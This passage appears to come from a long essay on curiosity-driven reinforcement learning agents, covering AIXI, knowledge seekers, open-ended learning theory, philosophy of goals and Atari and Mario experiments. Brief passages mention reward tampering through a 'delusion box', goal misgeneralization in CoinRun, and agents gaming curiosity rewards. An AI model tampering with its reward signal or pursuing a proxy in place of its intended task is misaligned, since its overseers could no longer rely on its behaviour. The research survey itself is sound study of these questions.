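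AIXI may also keep to a routine because of its starting beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from some chosen policy. AIXI then sticks to that policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not close to zero. An observer could mistake this for the pursuit of a goal, when the agent is only avoiding a punishment that exists in its beliefs and not in its environment.

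The knowledge seeker appears safer than the agents in the theorem. Orseau and colleagues showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal if no policy could do better from there, whereas a trapped knowledge seeker loses everything it could have learned outside. AIXI and the knowledge seeker also weigh each world by its probability and can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, but asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable world, however improbable.

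Curiosity alone gives no protection. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores much as a knowledge seeker does, and is more likely to start an expedition the more it expects to learn. But Inq explores to guarantee its later rewards in every computable world, so the theorem applies to it.

One objection is that nobody needs such a broad guarantee. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, a reader pointed out that the guarantee covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that we can do well in ours without testing for that. The reply was that even under more realistic uncertainty, we must either forgo some knowledge or risk destruction. This seems right, but it leaves room for a sensible compromise that the theorem's agents cannot make. Cohen and colleagues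 propose such a compromise, an agent that lets a trusted mentor explore for it, asks for help less and less often, and eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other, so that every mistake is reversible. A simulator that resets after each episode has much the same effect.

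### Endless learning under one objective

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) shows by counterexample that endless learning doesn't need an endless supply of new goals, even though a knowledge seeker with finite uncertainty eventually runs out of things to learn.

They work with bandits, which are problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choices never change the world. Their central concept is the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ, which is the least information about the world that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

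B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

θ stands for the unknown facts about the world, A is the action, and I is mutual information. Strictly, the minimum is a limit that may not be reached. Suppose one of eight levers gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An agent with no information about which lever is rewarded can pick at random and get 1/8 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To get 1 every time, it has to identify the rewarded lever, which takes 3 bits.

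They define an environment as open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grows at least in proportion to T. In such an environment, improvement always depends on new information.

No environment with a finite set of actions passes this test. Specifying one of |A| actions takes at most log|A| bits, so no reward level can have a higher bit-equivalent. With eight levers, the limit is 3 bits. An agent could gain far more information by reading a lever's payoff to a million decimal places, but it would still only need to know which lever to pull. An infinite row of unrelated levers also fails. After T steps the agent has tried at most T of them, so the average is at most log T, or about 20 bits after a million steps.

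The "insatiable" bandit does pass. We can picture it as an infinite row of switches, each of which adds a hidden amount to the payoff when it is on. The amounts come from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and sees the total payoff plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 on average. An agent that knew the first 100 switches exactly and turned on only the helpful ones would earn about 8.3 per step. With 1,000 switches it would earn about 83. The agent can always earn more, but only by learning about more switches.

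Standard algorithms such as Thompson sampling fail here. Thompson sampling draws one guess about the world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. With infinitely many unknown switches, every guess includes infinitely many good ones, so the algorithm has no valid action to choose. If the designers restrict it to the first M switches, it can act but can never use more than M bits. Zhu and Van Roy solve this by letting the agent consider more switches over time, so that it learns about a few before moving on to others. They also prove that no agent can beat linear growth, and that a version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is open-ended too, so the result does not depend on unlimited payoffs.

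The agent's objective is always the payoff. Its first-order goals, such as finding out whether switch 4,017 is worth turning on, keep changing, and each matters only because of what it adds to the payoff. Open-ended learning is therefore compatible with a single unifying goal. The agent would lose interest in a new row of switches that had no effect on the payoff, even though its testing of one switch after another might look like a search for novelty.

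This proof shows that the combination is possible, but not how common it is. The designers supplied both the objective and the schedule for widening the agent's attention. Choices in a bandit also never change the world, so the agent has no keys to collect or skills to build, and learning is the only way it can prepare for later choices.

### Short horizons and trained networks

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) programmed small approximations of AIXI and the knowledge seekers and ran them in grid mazes, mostly 10 squares by 10. The agents updated their beliefs by the rules of probability but planned only six steps ahead, by sampling possible futures. With their discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6% of the total weight of the future. Aslanides and colleagues note that longer plans required too much computation,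 and that the resulting agents were short-sighted and behaved partly at random.

Some of the theory's predictions held in practice. In one run, the information-gain agent walked past a dispenser of reward and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. When the dispenser's location was the only thing the agent didn't know, it wandered at random after finding the dispenser. The simpler knowledge seekers stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were random. But the agents planned less far ahead than the theory assumes. An agent using Thompson sampling could do nothing useful when it guessed that the dispenser was more than six steps away.

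Trained neural networks are further from the ideal. They have no explicit list of possible worlds and, as in CoinRun, they may not be pursuing their reward. The delusion box argument depends on the agent working out in advance what tampering would bring. A network trained by trial and error would usually have to find the box by chance, after which training would reinforce using it. Agents can also learn to survive without reasoning about code, as some game players trained on curiosity alone did. The theorem about ruin concerns unlimited time and a guarantee that no trained network has, so it is little help in predicting how a particular network will explore.

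The result on endless learning has a different limit, which is memory. A network with a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of any other memory can hold only some number k of bits. Its choice of action can therefore carry at most k bits of information about the world, so by Zhu and Van Roy's definition it must eventually stop improving, just as an agent with eight levers does. For a network with billions of weights, this limit is very high, and a short horizon or a poor supply of tasks would probably stop its improvement much sooner.

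## Whether a drive for novelty or learning progress counts as a unifying goal

Zhu and Van Roy's switch-testing agent had an objective, the payoff, that was separate from its curiosity. Many exploratory agents have no such objective. Suppose a mouse spends a day alone in a barn. It learns to open a latch, then chews a rope, then works out which floorboards creak. It drops each activity once it has nothing more to learn from it. The mouse seems to have one goal, finding new things, but also many unrelated goals.

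Both descriptions fit what the mouse did, so we need to ask whether the drive for novelty organises the mouse's behaviour or only summarises it. A drive summarises an agent's behaviour if it correctly describes what the activities have in common. It organises the behaviour if the agent also chooses, orders and drops its activities for the sake of whatever the drive seeks. Only a drive that organises behaviour meets the definition of a unifying goal. For example, if all of a woman's favourite foods were salty, "she likes salt" would summarise her meals. If she also lost interest in olives after eating crisps, and packed salt for a trip abroad, her liking for salt would be organising her meals.

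### Science, art and jokes from one drive

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber argues that science, art, music and jokes are by-products of a single drive to compress one's experience better. Newton's law of gravity compresses long records of falling apples into a short rule. A song appeals to listeners when its pattern is learnable but not yet predictable, so the theory predicts that they will avoid songs they have just heard ten times and songs that sound random. A joke connects familiar ideas through a regularity that the audience had not noticed. On this account, the main difference between scientists and artists is that scientists must state the new regularity formally.

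If this is right, the latch, the rope and the floorboards attract the mouse for the same reason. But that reason might only summarize what attracts the mouse, without being a goal it pursues. A physicist might enjoy physics because it yields compression progress, but refuse to give it up for a career in comedy that would yield more. Schmidhuber proposes an experiment in which people learn sequences of events and rate their enjoyment, to test whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. A positive result would be evidence that the drive exists, but it would not show that people arrange their activities around it.

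An agent that arranged its activities around compression progress might do little science or art. At a 2009 talk by Schmidhuber, an audience member described a machine that encrypts long, regular strings of digits and later reveals the key. A million encrypted binary digits look random, so storing them takes about a million bits. Once the machine reveals the key, a short program can reproduce the whole string, and the agent makes nearly a million bits of progress. The machine can then start on another string. An agent that built these machines, kept them running and ignored everything else would clearly have a unifying goal.

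*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) points out that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition don't interest people. The variety in Schmidhuber's examples may therefore be partly because the drive for compression progress only loosely organises people's lives.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis gives a more general reason to think the mouse has one goal. If every goal amounts to maximising a reward, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, then an agent trained on learning progress has one goal because it has one reward signal.

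Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences have to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start with four conditions from standard utility theory:

- the agent can compare any two prospects;
- its preferences never run in a circle;
- mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change which of the two it prefers;
- if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

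If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign a utility u to every possible history so that the agent always prefers the higher expected utility. The reward for an event t that follows a history h is then just the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Any consistent set of preferences produces a single reward, even if the preferences are unrelated. A mouse that likes cheese, bells and string, each for its own sake, has three goals, but it might still maximise a single reward, such as the total number of cheeses it has eaten, bells it has rung and strings it has chewed.

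The reward in this formula can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth condition is needed for the reward to depend only on the latest step. Roughly, an earlier event may shrink the difference in value between two later prospects, as discounting does, but it cannot change which is better. A preference for novelty violates this condition, because seeing a red room makes a second red room less attractive than a blue one.

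Bowling and colleagues also discuss a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which we can picture as a mouse that alternates between two rooms, each with a lever and a button. The mouse wants to press the lever in one room and the button in the other, but doesn't care which room gets which. For lever-then-button to beat lever-then-lever, the button in the second room must earn more than the lever there. But for button-then-lever to beat button-then-button, that lever must earn more than the button. No reward for single presses can do both. Designers can solve the problem by making the reward depend on a record of earlier presses, much as a visit bonus depends on a record of earlier visits.

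An agent can also have a clear purpose that no single reward expresses. Suppose a robot wants to discover as much as possible while breaking no more than half a cup on average. Plan A makes one discovery and breaks nothing. Plan B makes three discoveries and breaks one cup, so the robot must choose A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or does nothing. Plan B then breaks half a cup on average, which is within the limit, and yields an average of 1.5 discoveries, compared with 0.5 for plan A. The robot now prefers B, which violates the condition about mixing prospects. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that goals with limits of this kind can fall outside the hypothesis.

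The reward hypothesis can hold for a hundred unrelated tastes and fail for a single well-organised purpose, because it is about whether we can express preferences as a reward. We can't use it to count an agent's goals.

### Training on novelty and wanting novelty

A reward formula describes the training signal, but a trained agent may pursue something else, as happened in CoinRun. *Two notions of a goal* discusses alignment researcher Alex Turner's more general argument that trained agents do not try to obtain reward.

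When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, Turner argues, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot need not have represented the reward. If the bin stood in a blue room, Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to care about reward than about blue walls. Training favours agents that earn high rewards, but it equally favours agents that want whatever reliably goes along with the reward.

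On this view, a mouse trained with a bonus for visiting new squares may learn to like doorways, long corridors and moving fast. "A liking for novelty" would then summarise these preferences, even though the mouse doesn't like novelty itself.

Turner limits the argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. It does not cover agents such as AIXI, which search through possible plans for the one with the most reward. Turner has since acknowledged that a language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward. Presumably it could do the same for thoughts about novelty.

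Novelty may also be harder to replace with a substitute than cheese is. If cheese is always behind a doorway, a mouse that seeks doorways will keep finding cheese, and training will not correct it. But if the reward is for new squares, the bonus behind each familiar doorway shrinks, and further training should weaken the mouse's tendency to seek those doorways. To keep earning the bonus, the policy has to respond to something that tracks newness, such as a memory of where the mouse has been.

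A reward for novelty or learning progress shapes an agent only during training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric used in training from the target states that the agent learns to bring about, and notes that the two can differ once training stops. In Schmidhuber's example of a room of red and blue boxes, the agent learned to open the next unopened red box because red boxes held learnable patterns. If an experimenter moves the patterns to the blue boxes, an agent that is still training should eventually switch to blue, but one whose training has ended may go on opening red boxes full of noise, unless it learned to track where it was making progress. Its behaviour would be persistent, but its goal would be to open red boxes rather than to learn.

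### Wanting each new thing

Even an agent that responds to newness may not want novelty as such. Imagine two museum visitors who stop only at exhibits they have never seen. The first becomes absorbed in a whale skeleton because she wants to know how whales are built, while the second just wants to see something unfamiliar. If the museum had replaced the skeleton with an equally unfamiliar meteorite, only the first visitor would have missed anything. Novelty is the second visitor's aim, whereas for the first it is a condition of becoming interested.

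*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a similar difficulty about reward in people. If reward is an inborn signal and we do everything for its sake, then love and science become mere means of producing the signal. Critics have long made this objection to the theory that people only want pleasure. If reward is instead the achievement of goals we acquire during life, we have to explain how we learned those goals, and learning seems to require a goal already. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away things are. The mind tries to estimate and increase this quantity, which he calls "basic value". A person who knows that a signal is fake can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion.

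To test whether a curious agent wants novelty or learning for its own sake, we could give it a kaleidoscope that produces an endless series of new, learnable patterns that don't help with anything else. If it wants them for their own sake, it should keep watching. If it instead treats novelty as evidence that it is learning something useful, it should lose interest once it understands the device.

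De Font-Reaulx's theory alone is not enough to establish whether the mouse in the barn has one goal. It implies that every motivation aims at basic value, which is defined by its role as the quantity that regulates motivation. Any agent whose choices depend on such a quantity would therefore count as unified, including the mouse that likes cheese, bells and string.

### Curiosity as a means to something else

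Curiosity might organise everything an agent does and still serve another purpose. Schmidhuber accepts this for many systems, whose real goal is to solve externally set problems. He recommends building curiosity into them because a better understanding of the past usually helps an agent plan, especially when external rewards are rare. In principle, a sufficiently general learner could discover the value of curiosity for itself, but that might take an enormous amount of computation.

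*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives an evolutionary version of this idea, which *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) develops further. They score each agent's life with a fitness function, a stand-in for reproductive success, and search for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The best reward function may include a reward for exploring, even if exploring contributes to fitness only indirectly. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success.

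This makes curiosity a means from the point of view of evolution or a designer, but not necessarily for the agent. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and others crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Learned rewards generally lose their attraction when food stops following them. The attraction of exploring did not fade, which suggests that these animals had not merely learned that exploring leads to food.

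By the test of means-end dependence, the rats do not explore in order to eat. But evolution favours their curiosity because it helps them survive, and would gradually favour less curious rats if it stopped helping. Similarly, a designer's training system can favour exploration because it is useful, even if the agent does not explore for that reason.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed a search algorithm called novelty search, deny that novelty is an objective in the usual sense. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) argues that rewarding a search for getting closer to its objective can lead it into dead ends and keep it from reaching that objective. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) adds that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the path to them. Stanley's slides on the subject suggest collecting stepping stones instead of worrying about where the search is heading.

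Advocates of novelty search use "objective" to mean a particular destination, and novelty is not one. But a unifying goal does not need an endpoint. Staying healthy has none, yet it can determine what a person eats, when she sleeps and which jobs she turns down. Their view counts against unification for a different reason. An agent that collects stepping stones without regard to where they lead does not choose any of them for the sake of a later one, so its behaviour may have a consistent pattern but lacks means-end dependence.

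### Plans of life and the rotation of crops

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguishes two kinds of end that could unify a human life: a dominant end, to which a person subordinates every other aim, and an inclusive end, the fulfilment of a whole plan with room for many separate aims. Rawls thought that subordinating everything to one end would strike us as irrational, or even mad, because human aims are so varied.

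A far-sighted novelty seeker could look like either case. Its activities may be varied, but it settles every conflict between them by the same standard. If the mouse has time for only the rope or the latch, it chooses whichever leads to more novelty overall. That makes novelty a dominant end, despite the variety.

Rawls also describes a drive that resembles learning progress, but he does not treat it as the goal of a life. According to his "Aristotelian Principle", people enjoy exercising their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the abilities develop and the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. A woman who devotes her life to restoring boats may find the work satisfying partly for this reason, and may have chosen it over an easier hobby because of it. The drive helps explain why restoring boats is her unifying goal, but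 she still does it for the sake of the boats.

Bernard Williams wrote about "ground projects", which give a person much of their life's meaning and a reason to go on living. None of the mouse's activities could play that role, because it abandons each one without regret. The search for novelty perhaps could, though it might not last. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams discusses a fictional woman who has lived for more than 300 years by taking an elixir. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has already happened to her, and she chooses to die because she is bored. Similarly, an agent that lives for novelty has a reason to continue only while it expects to find more. The search for novelty can still be its unifying goal, since such a goal has to persist over time but not forever.

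The closest thing in older philosophy to a curiosity-driven agent is probably the narrator of "Rotation of Crops", an essay in Søren Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843). This fictional young man calls boredom the root of all evil and sets out a method for avoiding it. He looks down on people who keep moving, from the country to the city and then abroad, like a farmer always looking for new soil. He prefers to stay in one field and change the crops and how he grows them. He remarks that a prisoner in solitary confinement can find a spider very entertaining. He also advises against friendship, marriage and official posts, because they would tie him down, and recommends learning to forget.

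Novelty does organise this man's choices. He turns down attractive opportunities for its sake, and he limits himself so that he won't run out of things to enjoy. In the second part of the book, an older character, Judge William, objects that such a life has no continuity and becomes a series of passing moods. Judge William may be right that the young man's experiences don't form a coherent whole, but they don't have to for him to have a unifying goal.

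The young man's art of forgetting also shows how a drive for novelty can conflict with a drive for learning. A novelty seeker may gain by forgetting, because a forgotten experience can be new again. But an agent that wants to understand more of the world usually has to remember what it has learned, since earlier knowledge lets it learn harder things. Experimenters should therefore check whether a supposedly curious agent tries to preserve what it has learned.

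### Three tests for an organising drive

If a drive for novelty or learning progress organises an agent's behaviour, the agent should do a dull task now when doing so leads to more novelty or learning later. The far-sighted agent did this when it practised a dull skill to unlock the hard puzzles. The agent should also stop doing the dull task once it learns that the task leads to nothing new.

If an agent only spaced out its pleasures, that would be weaker evidence of a unifying goal. Looks argues that people like rewards that arrive in a way that keeps them from being satisfied too soon, and attributes this to an irrational way of discounting the future. Someone who makes a detective novel last a week may be managing their impatience rather than maximising what they learn.

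To pass the test, an agent must also predict how much it would learn from an activity before choosing it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that information gain and learning progress measure learning only after it has happened. Such predictions are hard to learn, because an activity becomes less interesting as the agent masters it, and the agent may need a whole round of training to find out how much one activity taught it. It is also hard to tell which of many experiences caused an improvement. An agent could therefore have a drive for learning progress and still predict it too poorly to organise its activities around it.

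Future learning progress is somewhat predictable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, for an idealised model of compression, that the chance of another breakthrough on the same data shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. They found the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer program. This suggests that an agent should give up on a puzzle after a long time without progress. But if it applied this rule to everything, it would also give up on the dull task in the test, where the plan includes a long stretch without progress.

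Experimenters could also satisfy the drive in another way. If an agent is digging a tunnel to reach a room full of new machines, and someone opens a door to the room, the agent should stop digging. The test is less informative about activities that are rewarding in themselves. An agent that always moves to the most novel object in sight will leave a latch when a more novel lever appears, but that shows only that it compares the two, not that it did anything for the sake of later novelty.

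A third sign is that the agent protects its capacity to keep learning, by avoiding damage to its sensors and memory and keeping itself supplied with power. Almost any lasting aim would give an agent reason to do this, so experimenters need a choice that separates learning from survival. They might offer the agent a sealed case that would keep it running for centuries but prevent it from learning more. An agent that mainly wants to survive should get in, while one that wants to learn should refuse, as Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker would.

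### A short-sighted robot and a far-sighted one

Suppose two robots have the same reward, learning progress, and each chooses the plan with the highest discounted sum of future rewards. The short-sighted robot has a discount factor γ of 0.5 and the far-sighted one has a γ of 0.99. Both stand in a workshop and know what each of three plans would bring:

- They can study an endless heap of scrap, which earns 0.2 per step.
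- They can clear rubble from a doorway, which takes 10 steps and earns nothing, and then study an endless supply of gadgets behind it at 0.5 per step.
- They can point their camera at the sun, which earns 1 for what they learn about glare but burns out the camera, so that they never learn anything again.

The scrap is worth 0.2/(1 − γ) in total, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The gadgets are worth γ¹⁰ × 0.5/(1 − γ), since the rewards begin 10 steps later. The table also includes a third robot with a γ of 0.9.

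| Plan | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the scrap | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Clear the rubble, then study the gadgets | 0.0005 × 2 ≈ 0.001 | 1.7 | 45 |
| Look at the sun | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | Look at the sun | Study the scrap | Clear the rubble |

The short-sighted robot burns out its camera rather than protecting its capacity to learn, and it will not clear the rubble. If someone opened the door, it would leave the scrap for the gadgets, but only because the gadgets give it more reward at the next step. It refuses the sealed case only because the case offers it nothing to learn. Learning progress accurately summarises these choices, including burning out the camera, which ends its learning.

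The far-sighted robot clears the rubble, but would stop if someone opened another way in or took the gadgets away. It avoids the sun and refuses the sealed case, so it is protecting its ability to learn, not just its survival. For this robot, learning progress is a unifying goal, even if the gadgets have nothing in common except that it can learn from them.

With these numbers, a robot avoids the sun if γ is above 0.8 but clears the rubble only if γ is above about 0.91. The robot with a γ of 0.9 therefore protects its camera but does not prepare for later learning. This shows that a drive can organise some of an agent's choices without organising others.

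All three robots have the same reward formula, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether learning progress is a unifying goal. We may not be able to tell from watching the robots either. If the workshop contained only the scrap heap, all three would study one piece after another and drop each when they had nothing more to learn from it.

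## Experiments with agents rewarded only for curiosity

Researchers have trained many agents on curiosity alone, mostly in video games. Games suit this work because experimenters can withhold the score during training and use it afterwards to check what the agent learned. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and most used prediction error or something close to it as the reward.

### Mario without a score

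In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) compared a curious agent to a flâneur, someone who strolls through a city with no particular destination. They trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. from the screen image. Its only reward was its error in predicting the features of the scene that its actions affect.

The agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, killing or dodging enemies on the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned to deal with enemies because this let it reach new parts of the game, whereas an agent that keeps getting killed sees only a small part and soon finds nothing surprising there.

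Clearing a pit 38% of the way through the level takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in and died every time, so it never learned that there was more to see on the other side.

On the third level, more curiosity training made the agent perform worse. After training on the first level, it achieved an average distance score of 319 on the third with no further training. After more curiosity training on the third level itself, its average fell to about 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past, and everything before that point had stopped being surprising. With almost no reward left to learn from, its policy slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues liken to boredom. An agent with some other lasting aim would still have had a reason to keep its skills.

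### Fifty-four environments

The largest experiment of this kind is the study in which Burda and colleagues introduced the reward scaling described earlier. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robots and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents saw only the screen and received no score.

They also received no signal that an episode had ended. Prediction error is never negative, so an agent that expects all reward to stop at death has a reason to stay alive, whatever it is curious about. Burda and colleagues point out that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The signal would therefore have revealed part of the game's objective to the agents. Earlier experiments had kept it, so some of the dodging by Pathak's Mario agent may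 have come from the signal rather than from curiosity.

Without the signal, how much reward an agent loses by dying depends on how much surprise remains at the start of the game, where death returns it. Suppose an agent in a cave can expect surprises worth 6 if it stays there. A risky jump has a 50% chance of reaching a secret room worth 10 and a 50% chance of killing the agent. If death ends all reward, the jump is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent stays. If death returns the agent to the start, where surprises worth 4 remain, the jump is worth 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the agent jumps. Once the start is familiar enough to be worth only 1, the jump is worth 5.5, and the agent stays again.

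The agents did surprisingly well by the games' own scores. Their results varied with how the designers condensed the screen image before the world model predicted it. The curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with features learned by inferring the agent's actions, and in 70% with features from a network that had random, untrained weights. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the game score.

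Burda and colleagues trained their agent on Mario for about 100 times as long as Pathak's team had. When they also ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The reward was still curiosity alone, so where a curious agent gets stuck seems to depend heavily on how well the learning algorithm works.

The agents' goal was clearer in Pong. Against the game's built-in opponent, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of bounces. Burda and colleagues then had a curiosity-driven agent control both paddles. The rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. One network with shared layers chose the moves for both sides, so this wasn't quite cooperation between rivals. But the agent had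 no reason to win a point for either side, since a point ends the rally.

Curiosity did not help at all in some games. The study gives Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of games where exploring had little to do with scoring or the agent explored badly. In a few others, the agents played almost at random or even seemed to minimise the score.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues had not seen any agent get stuck watching noise in their games, so they designed a test to make it happen. They used a maze of nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from a goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents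 learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough. Because these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, they presumably had more reason to leave the screen than an agent rewarded only for curiosity would have had.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that the trap can arise without a television in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game of keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the player's last action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for prediction error and the game's score ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because the random repeats made it impossible to predict whether one more step near the boundary would carry it across. Similar behaviour appeared in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall.

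Random network distillation avoids this problem by changing what the agent has to predict. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen, and its error is the reward. The error tends to be large for unfamiliar screens and small for familiar ones. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so the agent isn't rewarded for failing to predict the next screen.

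### Keys in Montezuma's Revenge

Agents trained on this reward alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors because this led to new rooms. But their scores did not stay high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to keep interacting with an object once the interaction had become repetitive. The reward formulas predict this turnover.

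The agents took keys and then used them, but this doesn't establish means-end dependence. Picking up a key is a rare event that earns its own bonus, so the agents might have taken keys even if the keys opened nothing.

The game's first level is a better test. It has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to leave two of the easier doors shut and save the keys. The agents rarely did this, and only by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can handle local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

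In this case, the agents were also trained on the score, which rewarded them immediately for opening the easy doors. They also gave little weight to distant surprises. The discount factor for curiosity was usually 0.99, which reduces a surprise 300 steps away to about 5% of its full value, compared with about 74% at 0.999. Raising the factor to 0.999 helped agents trained without the score find more rooms, but agents trained with it performed worse. So a longer horizon does not reliably make a trained network better at planning.

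### Detachment and derailment

A curious agent may also abandon a promising area because it has forgotten the way back. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent uses up. In their example of what they call detachment, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east one and explores all of it. Half of the west maze is still new, but the path to it no longer earns any reward, and the network has probably forgotten the route. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* adds that an agent struggles to keep an accurate value estimate for a distant place it no longer visits.

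Derailment occurs when the agent does try to go back, but random actions knock it off course. Learning algorithms add these actions to encourage exploration, and on a long route at least one is likely to derail the agent. If each of 100 steps carries a 2% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt, the agent will complete the route only about 13% of the time.

The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without taking random actions, usually by restoring a saved game state, and then explores from there. It averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 11,500 for the best curiosity methods of the time. On Pitfall, where no curiosity method had scored above zero, it averaged 59,494 when the designers supplied the player's position and room number.

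Ecoffet and colleagues presented detachment and derailment as a hypothesis, and these scores don't prove it. Restoring a saved game spares the agent from learning the route, which would help whatever the cause of the earlier failures. A later experiment with a simulated robot arm provides more direct evidence for derailment. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) compared Go-Explore with an agent rewarded for visiting rarely seen states, on the task of putting an object on a shelf. Both agents sorted states into the same categories. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, the curious agent had never completed the task and had reached only a fraction of the states. It earned curiosity rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

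Detachment can make an agent look more fickle than its reward alone would. The agent between the two mazes had not found anything better than the west maze. It would have earned more reward by going back, but it no longer knew how. When an agent drops a project, experimenters therefore need to check whether it could still have continued.

Go-Explore's persistence is also not evidence that a policy has a lasting goal, because the archive and the rule for choosing from it belong to the wider training system. In the Atari experiments, exploration from each saved state consisted of random actions.

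### Survival as a by-product of curiosity

In many of these games, agents learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it, even after the experimenters removed the end-of-episode signal. Burda and colleagues report that the agents avoided dying because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. In Breakout, for example, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which gives the agent more to be curious about. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict.

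This is good evidence that a shared subgoal can emerge without anyone teaching it. Agents in different games, with different first-order goals, learned to protect themselves. But each agent learned this within one game, and what it learned depended on that game's reset rule. If death had led to a level the agent had never seen, the same reward would have favoured dying. Experimenters could make that change and continue the training. If survival was only a means to reach new things, the agent should start to die on purpose. None of these studies included that test, so the explanation that agents avoid death because it returns them to familiar ground is plausible but unconfirmed.

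Burda and colleagues considered a similar case when they designed random network distillation. If points earned after a game over counted towards an agent's future reward, the agent might collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat this forever. They therefore counted future points only up to the game over, but kept counting future curiosity rewards beyond it.

Their agents also seem not to have valued survival for its own sake. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed close to dangerous objects instead of keeping away from them. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In one recorded episode, the novelty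 reward rose sharply several times when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it lost a life.

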